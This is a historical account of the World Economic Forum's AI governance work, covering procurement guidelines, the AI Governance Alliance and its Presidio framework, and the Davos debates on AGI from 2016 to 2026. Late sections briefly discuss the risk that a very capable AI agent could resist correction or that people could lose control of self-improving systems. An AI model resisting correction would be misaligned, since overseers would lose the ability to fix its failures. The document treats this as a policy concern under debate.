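# The World Economic Forum's leaders and its work on AI governance, from Klaus Schwab to Børge Brende and after

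## Schwab's Forum and its first AI programme, 1971 to January 2023

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit foundation in Geneva. Every January it gathers company heads, heads of government and academics in the Swiss mountain town of Davos for its Annual Meeting, which most people call Davos. Klaus Schwab, a German-born engineer and economist, founded the Forum in 1971, and hundreds of people came to its first conference that year, according to DW's *World Economic Forum chairman Klaus Schwab steps down* (2025). He led the Forum until he resigned in April 2025. Since 2016 the Forum has also run programmes on how governments and companies should govern artificial intelligence.

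Companies pay for most of the Forum's work through annual membership and partnership fees. A 2015 agreement with the Swiss government recognised the Forum as an international institution, but it has no founding treaty, and no state has given it authority to make rules, so it cannot fine companies or bind ministries. It holds meetings and publishes what participants draft. Any effect on AI therefore depends on others, usually government departments or firms, using those drafts.

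The World Economic Forum has a Board of Trustees, led by the chair, which oversees the organisation, and a Managing Board, led by the president, which runs it. The president is the chief executive and reports to the trustees, whom the Forum's *Leadership and Governance* page describes as guardians of its mission and values. Schwab's position made this division less clear. The Forum's *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2022) lists him as executive chairman, with Børge Brende, a former Norwegian foreign minister, as president beneath him. The Forum did not set a date for completing its move away from being "founder-managed" until its *Institutional update* (2024), which gave January 2025. Schwab, the founder, therefore still helped run the Forum throughout the years covered here, and its AI programme began with a thesis of his.

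### The Fourth Industrial Revolution

In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Schwab (2015) announced a technological revolution that would change how people live and work, and called on governments, companies, academics and civil society to respond to it together. In his book of the same title, published within weeks, Schwab (2016) counts three earlier industrial revolutions. Steam and railways brought mechanical production between about 1760 and 1840. Electricity and the assembly line brought mass production from the late nineteenth century, and computers, later joined by the internet, brought the digital revolution from the 1960s. He dates the fourth to around the turn of this century and says it rests on mobile internet, small cheap sensors and AI. He argues that it differs from the earlier three because physical, digital and biological technologies combine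 and speed one another up.

Schwab knew that some academics saw all this as a late stage of the third revolution, but he disagreed for three reasons. The first was speed, because he believed earlier revolutions had moved at a linear pace while this one was exponential, with each new technology helping to produce the next. The second was scope, because many technologies were combining at once and changing people's identity as well as their tools. The third was what he called systems impact, because whole countries, industries and societies were changing, rather than single products or trades.

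Some people continued to doubt the idea of a fourth industrial revolution. Wladawsky-Berger (2016), a former IBM executive, observed that nearly everyone accepts the distinction between the first and second revolutions, but some see the fourth as merely the evolution of the third. Jeremy Rifkin, an American economic theorist and author of *The Third Industrial Revolution* (2011), argued at length in January 2016 that the third revolution had not finished. He reasoned that digital technology turns sound, objects and living things alike into information, so blurring the physical, the digital and the biological is inherent to it.

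Some of Schwab's own evidence supports the doubters. To show how fast the new revolution spreads, he compares the spindle, which took almost 120 years to leave Europe, with the internet, which crossed the globe in under a decade. But he has already assigned the internet to the third revolution. Systems impact may show that something is a revolution, but it doesn't distinguish a fourth one from the earlier ones, since steam and electricity also remade whole societies. The exponential pace was also uneven. In a survey that Schwab reprints, 79% of respondents expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of all cars on US roads by 2025, but the actual share was far lower.

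The best reply starts from a remark Schwab makes almost in passing. He writes that the first industrial revolutions replaced muscle with mechanical power, and that now "enhanced cognitive power is augmenting human production". A machine that learns a task from examples differs in kind from one that carries out written instructions, and progress in AI since 2016 has made that difference much easier to see. This is a decent argument for treating AI as a break in history, but a much weaker one for the full set of changes Schwab describes, which also includes 3D printing, the blockchain and car-sharing.

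In 2016, AI was only one item on a long list. Most of what Schwab says about it concerns assistants such as Siri, lost jobs and the question of who is responsible for an algorithm's decision. He also quotes a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two other scientists that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". He then presents OpenAI, a non-profit founded a month earlier, as an encouraging development. The appendix lists "Existential threat to humanity" last among the possible harms from AI decision-making, with no discussion.

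Schwab's remarks on who should govern dangerous technologies mattered more for what the Forum did next. He wanted legally binding frameworks and expected treaties, but he feared that regulators would always trail the technology and concluded that "it may actually be up to the private sector and non-state actors" to lead. Two years later, in the World Economic Forum's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Book Calls for Urgent Upgrade* (2018), he asked for "systems leadership", meaning that rules, norms and infrastructure should be developed alongside a technology instead of after it. He pointed out that the world had needed more than a decade to agree on a collective response to climate change.

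### An office in San Francisco

To act on the thesis, the Forum announced the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) in 2016 and opened it in San Francisco in 2017. Murat Sönmez, a former software executive, ran it first, and Jeremy Jurgens, a Forum managing director, had taken over by 2022. Governments and companies lent it staff, called "fellows", who drafted policy tools with the Forum's own people. A government tried out each tool, and the centre then offered the result to other countries, partly through sister centres in places such as Brazil, Japan and the United Arab Emirates.

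Kay Firth-Butterfield, an English barrister, joined in 2017 and led the work on AI until 2023. VentureBeat's *U.K., Salesforce, and World Economic Forum debut AI procurement guidelines for governments* (2019) calls her the centre's director, but the Forum gave her the narrower title of head of artificial intelligence and machine learning. In May 2019 the Forum added a Global AI Council, whose members included Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Under Firth-Butterfield the team moved away from statements of principle, which were already plentiful, towards documents that officials and managers could work through. The one with the clearest record of use concerns procurement, or how public bodies buy things.

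### How to buy an AI system

The idea behind the procurement guidelines is that a government is a very large customer. It may have no AI law, but it can still refuse to buy a system that nobody can explain, and suppliers who want the contract will adapt. Fellows from the UK government's Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte and the software company Salesforce wrote them with Forum staff. A first version appeared in September 2019 and a fuller toolkit, the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), in June 2020. An official who follows its ten guidelines goes through roughly these steps:

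1. Rate the risk, so that the effort fits the purchase. The official looks at how sensitive and reliable the data are, whether people consented to this use of them, how many people the system will affect and whether they are vulnerable, and how far a human will check its output. A spam filter needs little scrutiny. A system for policing or child welfare needs the full procedure.

2. Describe the problem instead of specifying a product. One model is a British scheme, the GovTech Catalyst, in which five companies receive up to £50,000 each to build a prototype in 12 weeks and the best two then receive up to £500,000 each to develop it over a year.

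3. Explain in the call for bids why AI seems relevant, and drop it if a bidder offers a better solution without it. The official also names the public benefit sought and the failures to avoid, and carries out a first impact assessment before the purchase begins. A named person with the power to stop the project owns each risk.

4. Check the data early. If no usable data exist there is no point in discussing AI. Where the data have known gaps or historical bias, the official tells bidders so and asks how they would deal with it.

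5. Look up the national AI strategy and the laws that apply, and cite those laws in the call for bids.

6. Judge the bids with a mixed team, and favour systems whose decisions outsiders can understand and contest.

7. Plan for life after the sale. The supplier trains the staff, testing continues for as long as the system runs, and open licensing terms keep the buyer from depending on one vendor.

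A companion workbook in the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) adds a risk questionnaire, a tool for specifying and evaluating systems, and case studies. The Forum later sent it to NIST, the US standards agency, as a comment on the agency's planned framework for managing AI risk.

Britain went furthest. The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), official guidance for central departments, came out on the same day as the toolkit and credits the Forum's project with starting the work. It reorders the ten points and devotes one to avoiding "black box" algorithms and dependence on a single vendor. In its launch announcement, the World Economic Forum (2020) reported that the business department and the Food Standards Agency had used the guidelines in purchases, and that NHSX, the health service's digital unit, had also adopted them. Dubai's water and electricity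 authority used them to draft and review a proposal for a chatbot to answer its executives' questions about data.

Beyond that, there is less evidence of pilots than the Forum's summaries suggest. Alsop (2019), in *UK and Bahrain pilot AI procurement guidelines across government*, reported that Bahrain would pilot the guidelines. The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) lists Bahrain, India and the Emirates, along with the UK, as places where "various pilots and use cases" had happened. But a World Economic Forum (2022) article from the same month describes pilots in the UK and only workshops in the other three. Colombia, which the 2020 toolkit named as a coming pilot, is missing from the 2022 list.

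The best-documented trials were in Brazil. São Paulo's metro, which carries over five million passengers a day, wanted cameras and sensors on its trains to predict when the track would need repair. It used the guidelines on problem-led buying, legislation, mixed teams and approaching the market, set up an independent board of specialists to assess the risks, and carried out what the Forum calls Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment. In the other trial, at the Hospital das Clínicas, the country's largest health complex, most of the work went into connecting more than 60 separate IT systems, anonymising data and reorganising departments, rather than buying AI. The hospital's experience may be the more useful finding, since many public bodies are far from ready to buy AI.

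The Forum's white paper on these trials acknowledges two further limits. First, much government AI never passes through procurement. Public bodies in Brazil had built at least 33 of 44 known AI tools themselves, and a study of US federal agencies also found that more than half were built in-house. Second, the paper says "more evidence is needed" that the toolkit shapes the market as intended. The Forum did not propose common measures of success until this paper, two years after the launch, so the earlier pilots cannot show whether the guidelines led anyone to buy a safer or fairer system.

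In *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement*, the procurement specialist Sanchez-Graells had already reviewed the 2019 version point by point and identified problems. He liked the instruction to check data first, but found that elsewhere the guidelines helped buyers spot issues without helping to resolve them. Buyers are told to balance trade secrets against transparency, for example, or to make automated decisions contestable, when lawyers themselves had not settled how to do either. He also saw little point in copying applicable laws into a call for bids, because those laws bind the supplier anyway, but that instruction remained in the 2020 toolkit. He advised other governments to wait and see.

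Later evidence from Britain partly supports him. *Buying AI* (2024), published by London's Ada Lovelace Institute four years after the guidelines' launch, reviewed 16 laws, guidance papers and policy documents, including the UK version of the guidelines. It concluded that local councils still had no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. It also found more than 50 terms for social benefit across the documents, often undefined. The guidelines were written for central departments, so the failing is that of the documents as a whole, not of the guidelines alone.

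### Who gets a say

The team later published toolkits for company boards (2020), personnel departments (2021) and makers of AI products that children use (2022). In January 2021 the Forum launched the Global AI Action Alliance, with about 100 members from industry, government, universities and non-profits. The alliance's aims ranged from educating legislators and reducing bias to creating a certification mark for responsible AI systems (Scammell, *New World Economic Forum initiative aims to advance ethical AI*). Its co-chairs were Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, and Vilas Dhar, who leads a foundation that funds AI work for public benefit.

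An alliance on AI ethics co-chaired by the head of IBM is a fair example of what the Forum's critics dislike. The Forum calls its approach multistakeholder, meaning that companies and civil society take part alongside governments in shaping advice or rules. Critics answer that the participants are not equal, because companies fund the Forum and can spare the staff to take part, and so gain public influence that no voter gave them. In 2019 more than 400 civil society organisations asked the United Nations to end a partnership it had signed with the Forum that June, calling the agreement a corporate capture of the UN.

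The procurement project shows how this can happen without anyone behaving badly. Salesforce, which sells AI software, supplied one of the fellows who wrote the guidelines, and the World Economic Forum's *Leadership and Governance* lists Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, as a trustee for 2024–2025. The toolkit presents a Google Cloud exercise as a model human rights assessment. It also assures companies wary of stricter procurement rules that sensible rules can "actually open new markets" for them.

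Schwab answers that keeping officials and companies apart would be worse, because officials cannot write workable rules for a technology they do not understand, the people who understand it work in companies, and rules made without them arrive late. He insists that all interested parties should have a voice, and the Forum describes itself as independent and impartial. A simpler defence is that the Forum's drafts have no force until an accountable government adopts them. The guidelines lend some support to the Forum's case, because they include open licensing, contestable decisions and a readiness to buy something other than AI, which a vendor would not ask for. But the defence works only where the government has enough expertise to rewrite the draft, as Britain did. Ministries without such staff are the most likely to adopt the text unchanged, and the Forum aimed to spread the toolkit to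 countries around the world.

### AI on the Davos stage, 2016 to 2023

The theme of the January 2016 Annual Meeting was "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution". Stuart Russell and Roger Carr, chairman of the arms maker BAE Systems, took part in a session on what would happen if robots went to war. Carr warned that fully autonomous weapons would have no sense of responsibility or mercy.

In 2017 the Forum's risk survey identified AI as a technology in need of better governance, and by 2018 heads of government were discussing it. Theresa May, then the British prime minister, devoted much of her speech of 25 January 2018 to AI. She promised a national centre for data ethics and said that Britain would join the Forum's new council on AI. She focused on near-term risks, such as unfair decisions and extremist material online, and presented safe and ethical AI as a field in which Britain could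 lead.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a much darker view in January 2020, naming technological disruption alongside nuclear war and ecological collapse as a threat to human survival. He said automation might leave a large class of people with no economic use, and that anyone with enough data and computing power would be able to "hack" human beings, meaning understand them better than they understand themselves and steer them. He added that poorer countries could become data colonies of the United States or China.

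OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and seven weeks later it was widely discussed at Davos. On 18 January 2023 Schwab interviewed Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Nadella told him about a farmer in rural India who had used a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to ask, in his own language, about a government programme. Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts the same day. That week's programme also included a session called "AI and White-Collar Jobs".

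## The AI Governance Alliance and the Davos debates of 2024 and 2025

The Forum's procurement guidelines suited software ordered for a known job, such as predicting when a railway track needs repair. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, is harder to govern that way because one company's model can end up inside thousands of other companies' products. On 26 April 2023 C4IR opened a three-day summit on generative AI in San Francisco. According to the World Economic Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), C4IR worked with AI Commons, a non-profit supported by AI practitioners, academics and charities. The four co-chairs came from IBM, LinkedIn, AI Commons and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Schwab urged action "before the window of opportunity for guiding the technology closes".

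More than 100 people took part, and the World Economic Forum's *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* sets out the 30 recommendations that followed. The Presidio is the San Francisco park where the centre had its office. The participants wanted developers to label AI-generated content, have a varied group of testers attack each model to find flaws (red teaming), and share data and computing power more widely.

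### Who joined the Alliance

The World Economic Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance on 15 June 2023 to develop these recommendations into practical guidance (World Economic Forum, 2023). It was the Forum's second AI alliance, after the Global AI Action Alliance of January 2021. The new alliance has three working groups. Safe Systems and Technologies deals with how developers build models, Responsible Applications and Transformation with how organisations use them, and Resilient Governance and Regulation with what governments should do. Jeremy Jurgens, the head of C4IR, presented the Alliance at its launch. Cathy Li, who had joined the Forum from the advertising group WPP in 2018, led the Alliance.

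Four company executives endorsed it that day: Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Nick Clegg of Meta and Gary Cohn of IBM. Clegg argued in his endorsement that companies should develop powerful technology openly, which was also Meta's commercial strategy. By August all four sat on the ten-member steering committee, according to Emirates 24/7's *World Economic Forum selects Omar Al Olama for Steering Committee*. The other members were the ministers responsible for AI in the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda, a Qualcomm executive, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, and two academics, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee.

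Six of the committee's ten members came from companies and none from a civil society group, although the Forum described the Alliance as a meeting of business, government, academia and civil society. Members "advise on and review" what the Alliance publishes, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our Partners*, so Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM were reviewing guidance about their own products. OpenAI was not on the 2023 committee and joined later.

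The Alliance's wider membership was more mixed, with over 250 members from more than 200 organisations by January 2024. About 200 people attended a second San Francisco summit in November 2023. Each paper had a "knowledge partner", a consultancy that worked on it with the Forum. IBM Consulting was the partner for two of the first three papers and Accenture for the third.

### Who is responsible for which safeguard

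The three papers came out on 18 January 2024, during Davos. The most concrete is the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024). All seven of its project fellows worked for IBM, but the working group also included people from Google, Meta, Huawei and Tencent, and from non-profits such as Creative Commons and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. No one from OpenAI or Anthropic is listed as a contributor.

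The framework splits responsibility among four groups because they know different things about a model. Suppose a bank builds a customer chatbot on another company's foundation model, a large model trained once and then adapted to many uses. The bank doesn't know what went into the training, and the developer doesn't see what customers ask the chatbot. Creators build the model, and adapters (here, the bank) fit it to a task. Model users talk to it directly through the creator's interface, while application users, such as the bank's customers, reach it through another company's product.

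In the first stage, the creator records whether the model's training data is public, copyrighted, private or supplied by users, because each kind raises different legal questions. The paper then highlights two safeguards for each of the next three stages.

| Stage | Who acts | Safeguards | Weaknesses the paper admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Creator, with in-house validators and outside auditors | Red teaming; further training on people's ratings of the model's answers | Red teaming can miss unknown risks; ratings can introduce new biases |
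| Release | Creator | Documents explaining the model's data and limits; licences, user tracking and filters to restrict its use | Openness can conflict with trade secrets; licences lack common standards |
| Adaptation | Adapter | Regular checks that the model's output has not drifted from what it should be; hidden watermarks in the output | People can remove watermarks or paraphrase the text |

The adapter then builds the model into an application. People who use the creator's own interface skip the adaptation stage and its extra safeguards, so they depend on what the creator did earlier.

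The paper's main advice is to "shift left", a software engineering term for testing earlier in a product's life. Creators should start collecting the facts for their documentation while they are still building the model, and adapters should add safeguards before the model goes into an application. The best example is a person who uses a legal right to have their data deleted. If the data are already in a trained model, an adapter will struggle to stop the information from surfacing, and the creator may have to retrain the model at far greater cost than leaving the data out in the first place.

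The framework is weakest on release. It describes five levels of access, from a fully closed model to one that anyone can download, inspect and change. More access lets more people find faults, but it also makes misuse easier, and a creator can hardly monitor or filter a model that runs on somebody else's computer. The paper explains this trade-off well but doesn't say which models should be released at which level, or what test result should stop a release altogether, so a company could follow the framework closely and still release a dangerous model.

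The framework paper doesn't name any government or company that had adopted the framework. It says "some organizations" have already built the shift-left approach into their responsible AI development, but doesn't name them or credit the framework. Nine months later, the Alliance's governance report mentioned the framework only as one that governments might encourage companies to adopt. The paper also said a checklist for putting the framework into practice would follow, but none appears in the Alliance's later list of reports, the World Economic Forum's *Our Reports*. By comparison, the 2019 procurement guidelines had named British departments using them within a year.

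A company may do everything in the table without any influence from the Forum. Leading developers were already red teaming their models and training them on human ratings before the paper appeared, and the paper calls these two of the most widely used safeguards. It is more likely to help by giving companies further down the chain a shared vocabulary, a modest benefit that is hard to measure.

### Advice to companies and governments

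The second paper, the World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* (2024), is for managers deciding where to use the technology. Managers put each proposed use through three "gates", asking whether it serves the organisation's goals, whether the staff, data and computing power are ready, and whether the cost makes sense given the legal risk and the chance of reusing the work elsewhere. Most of this would apply to any large software purchase. The paper is more useful on jobs. It warns that clerical work is the most exposed to generative AI, that women have traditionally held many of these posts, and that in some developing countries the posts may disappear, closing one of women's routes into paid work.

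The World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024) compares four approaches to regulation. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk, China's measures on generative AI set specific rules, Canada's voluntary code sets out principles, and Japan's guidelines focus on outcomes and let companies choose the method. The paper recommends making countries' standards compatible, so that a company does not face different requirements in each market, and giving poorer countries a larger role in writing those standards.

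It also discusses whether AI threatens human existence, a question that got a single line in an appendix to Schwab's 2016 book. One side argues that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems, and that tackling the largest danger first might even prevent overregulation elsewhere. The other side argues that this danger is speculative and draws money and attention away from harms that researchers can already study. The paper presents both positions without choosing between them, as it does with the dispute over open and closed models. This is fair to the Alliance's members, who disagreed, but gives little help to a minister who has to set policy.

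The World Economic Forum published its fuller advice to governments, *Governance in the Age of Generative AI*, on 8 October 2024. Accenture worked on it with a group of over 110 members. The paper has three parts, called "harness past", "build present" and "plan future".

The first part advises governments to examine their existing laws before writing new ones. Privacy, copyright, consumer and competition law all apply to AI, but they sometimes conflict. For example, privacy law requires a bank to collect as little personal data as possible, while rules against money laundering require it to collect a great deal. The report also advises governments to settle who is liable when a system causes harm. It suggests that responsibility should depend on each company's control, influence and resources, with some room to judge individual cases, and that outputs should be traceable to their origins.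 It leaves open whether a country needs a dedicated AI agency. Some people want one to deal with the most capable models, while others think industry could capture a single agency more easily.

The second part covers tools other than regulation, including tax incentives, grants and public procurement for companies that can show responsible practice. It also recommends that governments give universities access to data and computing power, since the cost of generative AI has pushed much leading research into companies. The third part covers hiring and training officials, watching for new AI capabilities, preparing for several possible futures and cooperating with other countries.

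The advice to look at existing law first is sensible, and following it takes few resources, which helps a small country. It also suits companies that would rather not face new law, and the report focuses far more on encouraging good practice than on punishing bad practice. In their foreword, Li and Accenture's chief responsible AI officer describe the Alliance as "a sounding board for policy-makers", but they don't name a policy-maker who changed anything as a result.

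### Davos 2024: Altman, Nadella and LeCun

The World Economic Forum reported that barely an hour passed without a mention of AI at its Annual Meeting of 15 to 19 January 2024. The main attraction was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whose board had dismissed and then reinstated him two months earlier.

At a Bloomberg event in Davos, Altman said artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future" but would change the world and jobs "much less than we all think", OODA Loop reported. AGI is a system that can do roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can. On a Forum panel, he called his firing from OpenAI a "microcosm" of the strains to come and predicted that the stakes and tension would rise as AGI approached, according to CNBC Africa. That prediction is hard to reconcile with his claim that AGI would change less than people expect.

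On jobs, Altman expected people to work "at a little bit higher of a level of abstraction", choosing and directing more than producing. He pointed out that chess had never been more popular although computers had long since beaten the best players. That shows people still like to watch people, but it is weak evidence about an office where the customer only wants the result. The moderator, Fareed Zakaria, asked what the core competence of human beings would be. Hetzner (2024), in *ChatGPT’s creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better*, found Altman's answer unconvincing.

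His most useful remarks were about safety. Whiting (2024), in *Davos 2024*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made "massive progress" in getting its models to follow a set of values, but that the existing techniques would not scale to much more powerful systems and "we're going to need to invent new things". He thought deciding who should choose the values was even harder. To address both problems, he proposed releasing models gradually so that institutions had time to adapt. Gradual release works only if each new model is safe enough to learn from, and he had said that existing techniques would not be enough for much more powerful models.

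Nadella was more specific about regulation. In his conversation with Schwab on 16 January, which the World Economic Forum transcribed, he described two kinds of risk. The first, which included deepfakes and bioterrorism, was "here and now", and he said governments should address it through rules on how people use AI. The second was the "control problem", the possibility that a system begins to improve itself and people lose control of it. He wanted safety requirements in place before anybody used very large amounts of computing power to build such a system. He also favoured global standards, though he didn't know whether they needed a new agency. He was optimistic about work, and hoped AI would help return the world to annual growth of 2 to 3% after inflation.

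Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with the premise that AGI was close. On a panel that the World Economic Forum also transcribed, he said that progress in large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, was "saturating" because developers were running out of text. He supported this with a calculation:

- The largest models learn from about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at roughly two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person would need at least 150,000 years to read it.
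- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second. That comes to 20,000,000 × 3,600 × 16,000, or a little over 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much.

He concluded that machines would have to learn from video and other sensory data, which would require scientific breakthroughs that might take one year or ten. He wanted systems that could use a "world model" to predict the consequences of an action and plan accordingly. He said that once these worked, nobody in their right mind would keep using the current kind of language model.

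The arithmetic is right, but it compares different kinds of data. Most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment before, while people write text to pass on what they know. LeCun partly conceded this when he explained that predicting every pixel of a video had failed, and that a machine must learn to ignore most of the detail.

The other panellists accepted part of LeCun's case. Daphne Koller, who runs the drug discovery company Insitro, said models also had to learn cause and effect by experimenting on the world. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, agreed that the current method alone would not lead to AGI, though he told CNBC the same week that AGI would come "quite soon". Ng made the best objection. He said people are also bad at multiplying large numbers in their heads but do much better with pencil and paper. He argued that a scratchpad and other tools would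 likewise help models overcome some of their limits, and he expected agents that could work unsupervised for half an hour. Ng's forecast has proved much more accurate than LeCun's. Language models improved rapidly over the next two years, largely by reasoning at length before answering and by using tools.

LeCun also argued that AI systems would soon stand between people and nearly everything they read, so a few companies on the American West Coast should not own them all, and foundation models would have to be open. When the moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, mentioned that Altman had talked of building a machine beyond AGI and giving it away free, LeCun replied that OpenAI had no monopoly on good ideas and had profited from other people's published research. Ng added that too much regulation was a greater danger than too little. Three of the five panellists ran or had founded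 AI companies that stood to gain from open models or light rules, and LeCun worked for Meta, so the panel was unlikely to make a strong case for restriction.

Heads of government were more willing to talk about limits. China's premier, Li Qiang, said on 16 January that people must control machines and that AI development needed red lines. Schwab told Nadella that afternoon that he was pleased to hear Li commit to a global approach to regulation. Li and Schwab could agree on global rules fairly easily because neither had to say what the rules would forbid. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, named disinformation as a leading worry in her speech the same day, but she presented AI mainly as an opportunity for European industry and the AI Act as a way to build trust in AI.

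### Davos 2025 and the "Intelligent Age"

In a conversation in January 2024, Schwab reminded Nadella that AI was only one of many technologies in the Fourth Industrial Revolution. By the end, he was describing a move from a service economy to an "intelligent economy", faster than any earlier transition. He soon made this his main theme. The Annual Meeting of 20 to 24 January 2025, his last as the Forum's leader, was titled "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age", and the Alliance published a series of papers called *Industries in the Intelligent Age*.

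Schwab argued that AI, along with quantum computing and blockchain, was changing society as a whole and that countries would have to cooperate to manage the change. The new name put AI at the centre and so described events better, but his case for cooperation was the same one he had made nine years earlier.

Thompson returned to moderate a session on AGI. The World Economic Forum's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) asks whether AGI will be a force for progress or "a threat to the very fabric of humanity". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, was the panellist most worried about that threat. He warned at Davos that the catastrophic scenarios involve agents, systems that pursue goals by themselves, and he favoured research into powerful AI that answers questions without acting on the world. Ng, on the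 panel again, has long thought such fears overblown. Their main disagreement is over whether developers will be able to correct a very capable agent after it goes wrong, as engineers do with other products. Gradual release is a reasonable policy if they can, but if an agent can resist correction, developers may not get the chance to learn from the first serious failure.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in Davos that AI might surpass almost all people at almost everything around 2027 or soon after, and that societies would then have to rethink how they organise their economies. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, put AGI three to five years away in a podcast interview that month. Their forecasts were much bolder than LeCun's a year before, and Amodei expected far more disruption than Altman had. Both men ran companies that raise or spend billions based on such forecasts, though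 Amodei's economic warnings are not an obvious sales pitch.

The decisions that mattered most for AI that week were made in Washington. On 20 January Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. The next day, at the White House, he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Although the Davos meeting's theme was collaboration, he told it by video on 23 January that he would make the United States the world capital of AI, and he promised quick approval for power plants built beside data centres. The mood had changed even on weapons. A Davos panel in 2016 had discussed the dangers of autonomous arms, but Walsh (2025), in *NATO chief rushes AI adoption in warfare*,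 reported that the head of NATO now wanted armies to adopt AI faster.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on the day the meeting opened. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, reportedly at a much lower cost, and anyone could download it. Nadella said in Davos that people should take the Chinese work very seriously. Investors reacted the following Monday, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. R1 was also the best evidence yet for LeCun's side of the 2024 argument, that open models could compete. It fit the Presidio framework poorly, because a model's creator can no longer enforce most of the release-stage safeguards once people have downloaded the model.

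Several of the same people met again in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, at a summit hosted by the French government and unconnected with the Forum. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned Europe there against excessive regulation of AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration. Amodei afterwards called the summit a missed opportunity and repeated that very powerful systems could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

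## New leaders, Davos 2026 and a renamed AI programme, April 2025 to December 2026

The World Economic Forum (2025) announced on 21 April, three months after the 2025 meeting, that Schwab had resigned as chair and trustee with immediate effect. The trustees made their vice-chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of Nestlé, interim chair. They also hired a law firm to investigate anonymous whistleblowers' allegations about the Forum's leadership. The World Economic Forum (2025) reported that on 15 August the trustees found no evidence of "material wrongdoing" by Schwab but did find "minor irregularities", which they attributed to blurred lines between his personal contributions and the Forum's operations. Brabeck-Letmathe then stepped down. Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drugmaker Roche, became interim co-chairs.

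Brende resigned as president on 26 February 2026. Newly released files had shown that he dined several times with the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and exchanged messages with him, according to Fortune's *World Economic Forum head to resign over Epstein ties* (2026). Brende said that they had met only in business settings and that he had not known about Epstein's criminal past. The World Economic Forum (2026) said that an outside review found no concerns beyond those already disclosed. Alois Zwinggi, a managing director, became interim president while the trustees looked for a permanent one. The leadership list in the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), published in September, gives his title as "President and CEO", without "interim" but with an unexplained asterisk. Unless that change of title counts, the Forum had not publicly named a permanent president by early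 December.

On 4 December 2026 the trustees voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). She leaves the bank on 7 February 2027 and would start in the second half of March, and Fink and Hoffmann are staying on until then. She plans to accept, but the ECB's ethics committee must assess the offer first, according to Geo News' *Christine Lagarde elected as next World Economic Forum chair* (2026). Some outlets, including The Brussels Times in *Christine Lagarde elected president of World Economic Forum* (2026), wrongly called the post the presidency. Lagarde's statement on the offer listed technological challenges among several others but did not single out AI.

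### Brende and Fink on AI

Brende usually treated AI as an economic question. In São Paulo on 5 November 2025 he named AI, cryptocurrency and debt as possible financial bubbles. He also warned that cities full of back offices could become a new "Rust Belt" if AI replaced their white-collar workers. Business Report (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he welcomed five new technology centres for "bringing governments, industry and experts together around shared technology challenges", a remark too general to show what AI policy he favoured.

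Fink was more pointed when he opened the Annual Meeting on 20 January 2026. He said that the early gains from AI were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure, and asked what would happen to everyone else if AI did to white-collar workers what globalisation had done to blue-collar ones. The annual report's *Preface*, which co-chairs Fink and Hoffmann signed with Zwinggi, mentions AI governance as one of the issues the Forum had discussed that year but doesn't say what they want done about it.

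Fink has a large stake in the answer to his question. BlackRock leads an investment partnership that buys and builds data centres, and in October 2025 the partnership and its allies agreed to pay about $40 billion for a data centre company. Microsoft, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI belong to the partnership, and Fink interviewed the heads of all three at Davos.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft told him on 20 January that the industry would lose its "social permission" to use scarce energy unless AI improved things like health, education and public services. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most large models, was much more optimistic the next day. He called the construction of AI infrastructure the largest in human history and said it would need many electricians and plumbers. He added that hospitals now employed more radiologists, even though AI could read scans. Both points are fair, but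 construction jobs end when the building is finished, and radiologists do far more than read scans. We can't infer much from either example about a junior office worker whose whole job a model can do.

On 22 January Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2030 or 2031. He has often missed his own deadlines, but his date for AI surpassing any individual was close to Dario Amodei's.

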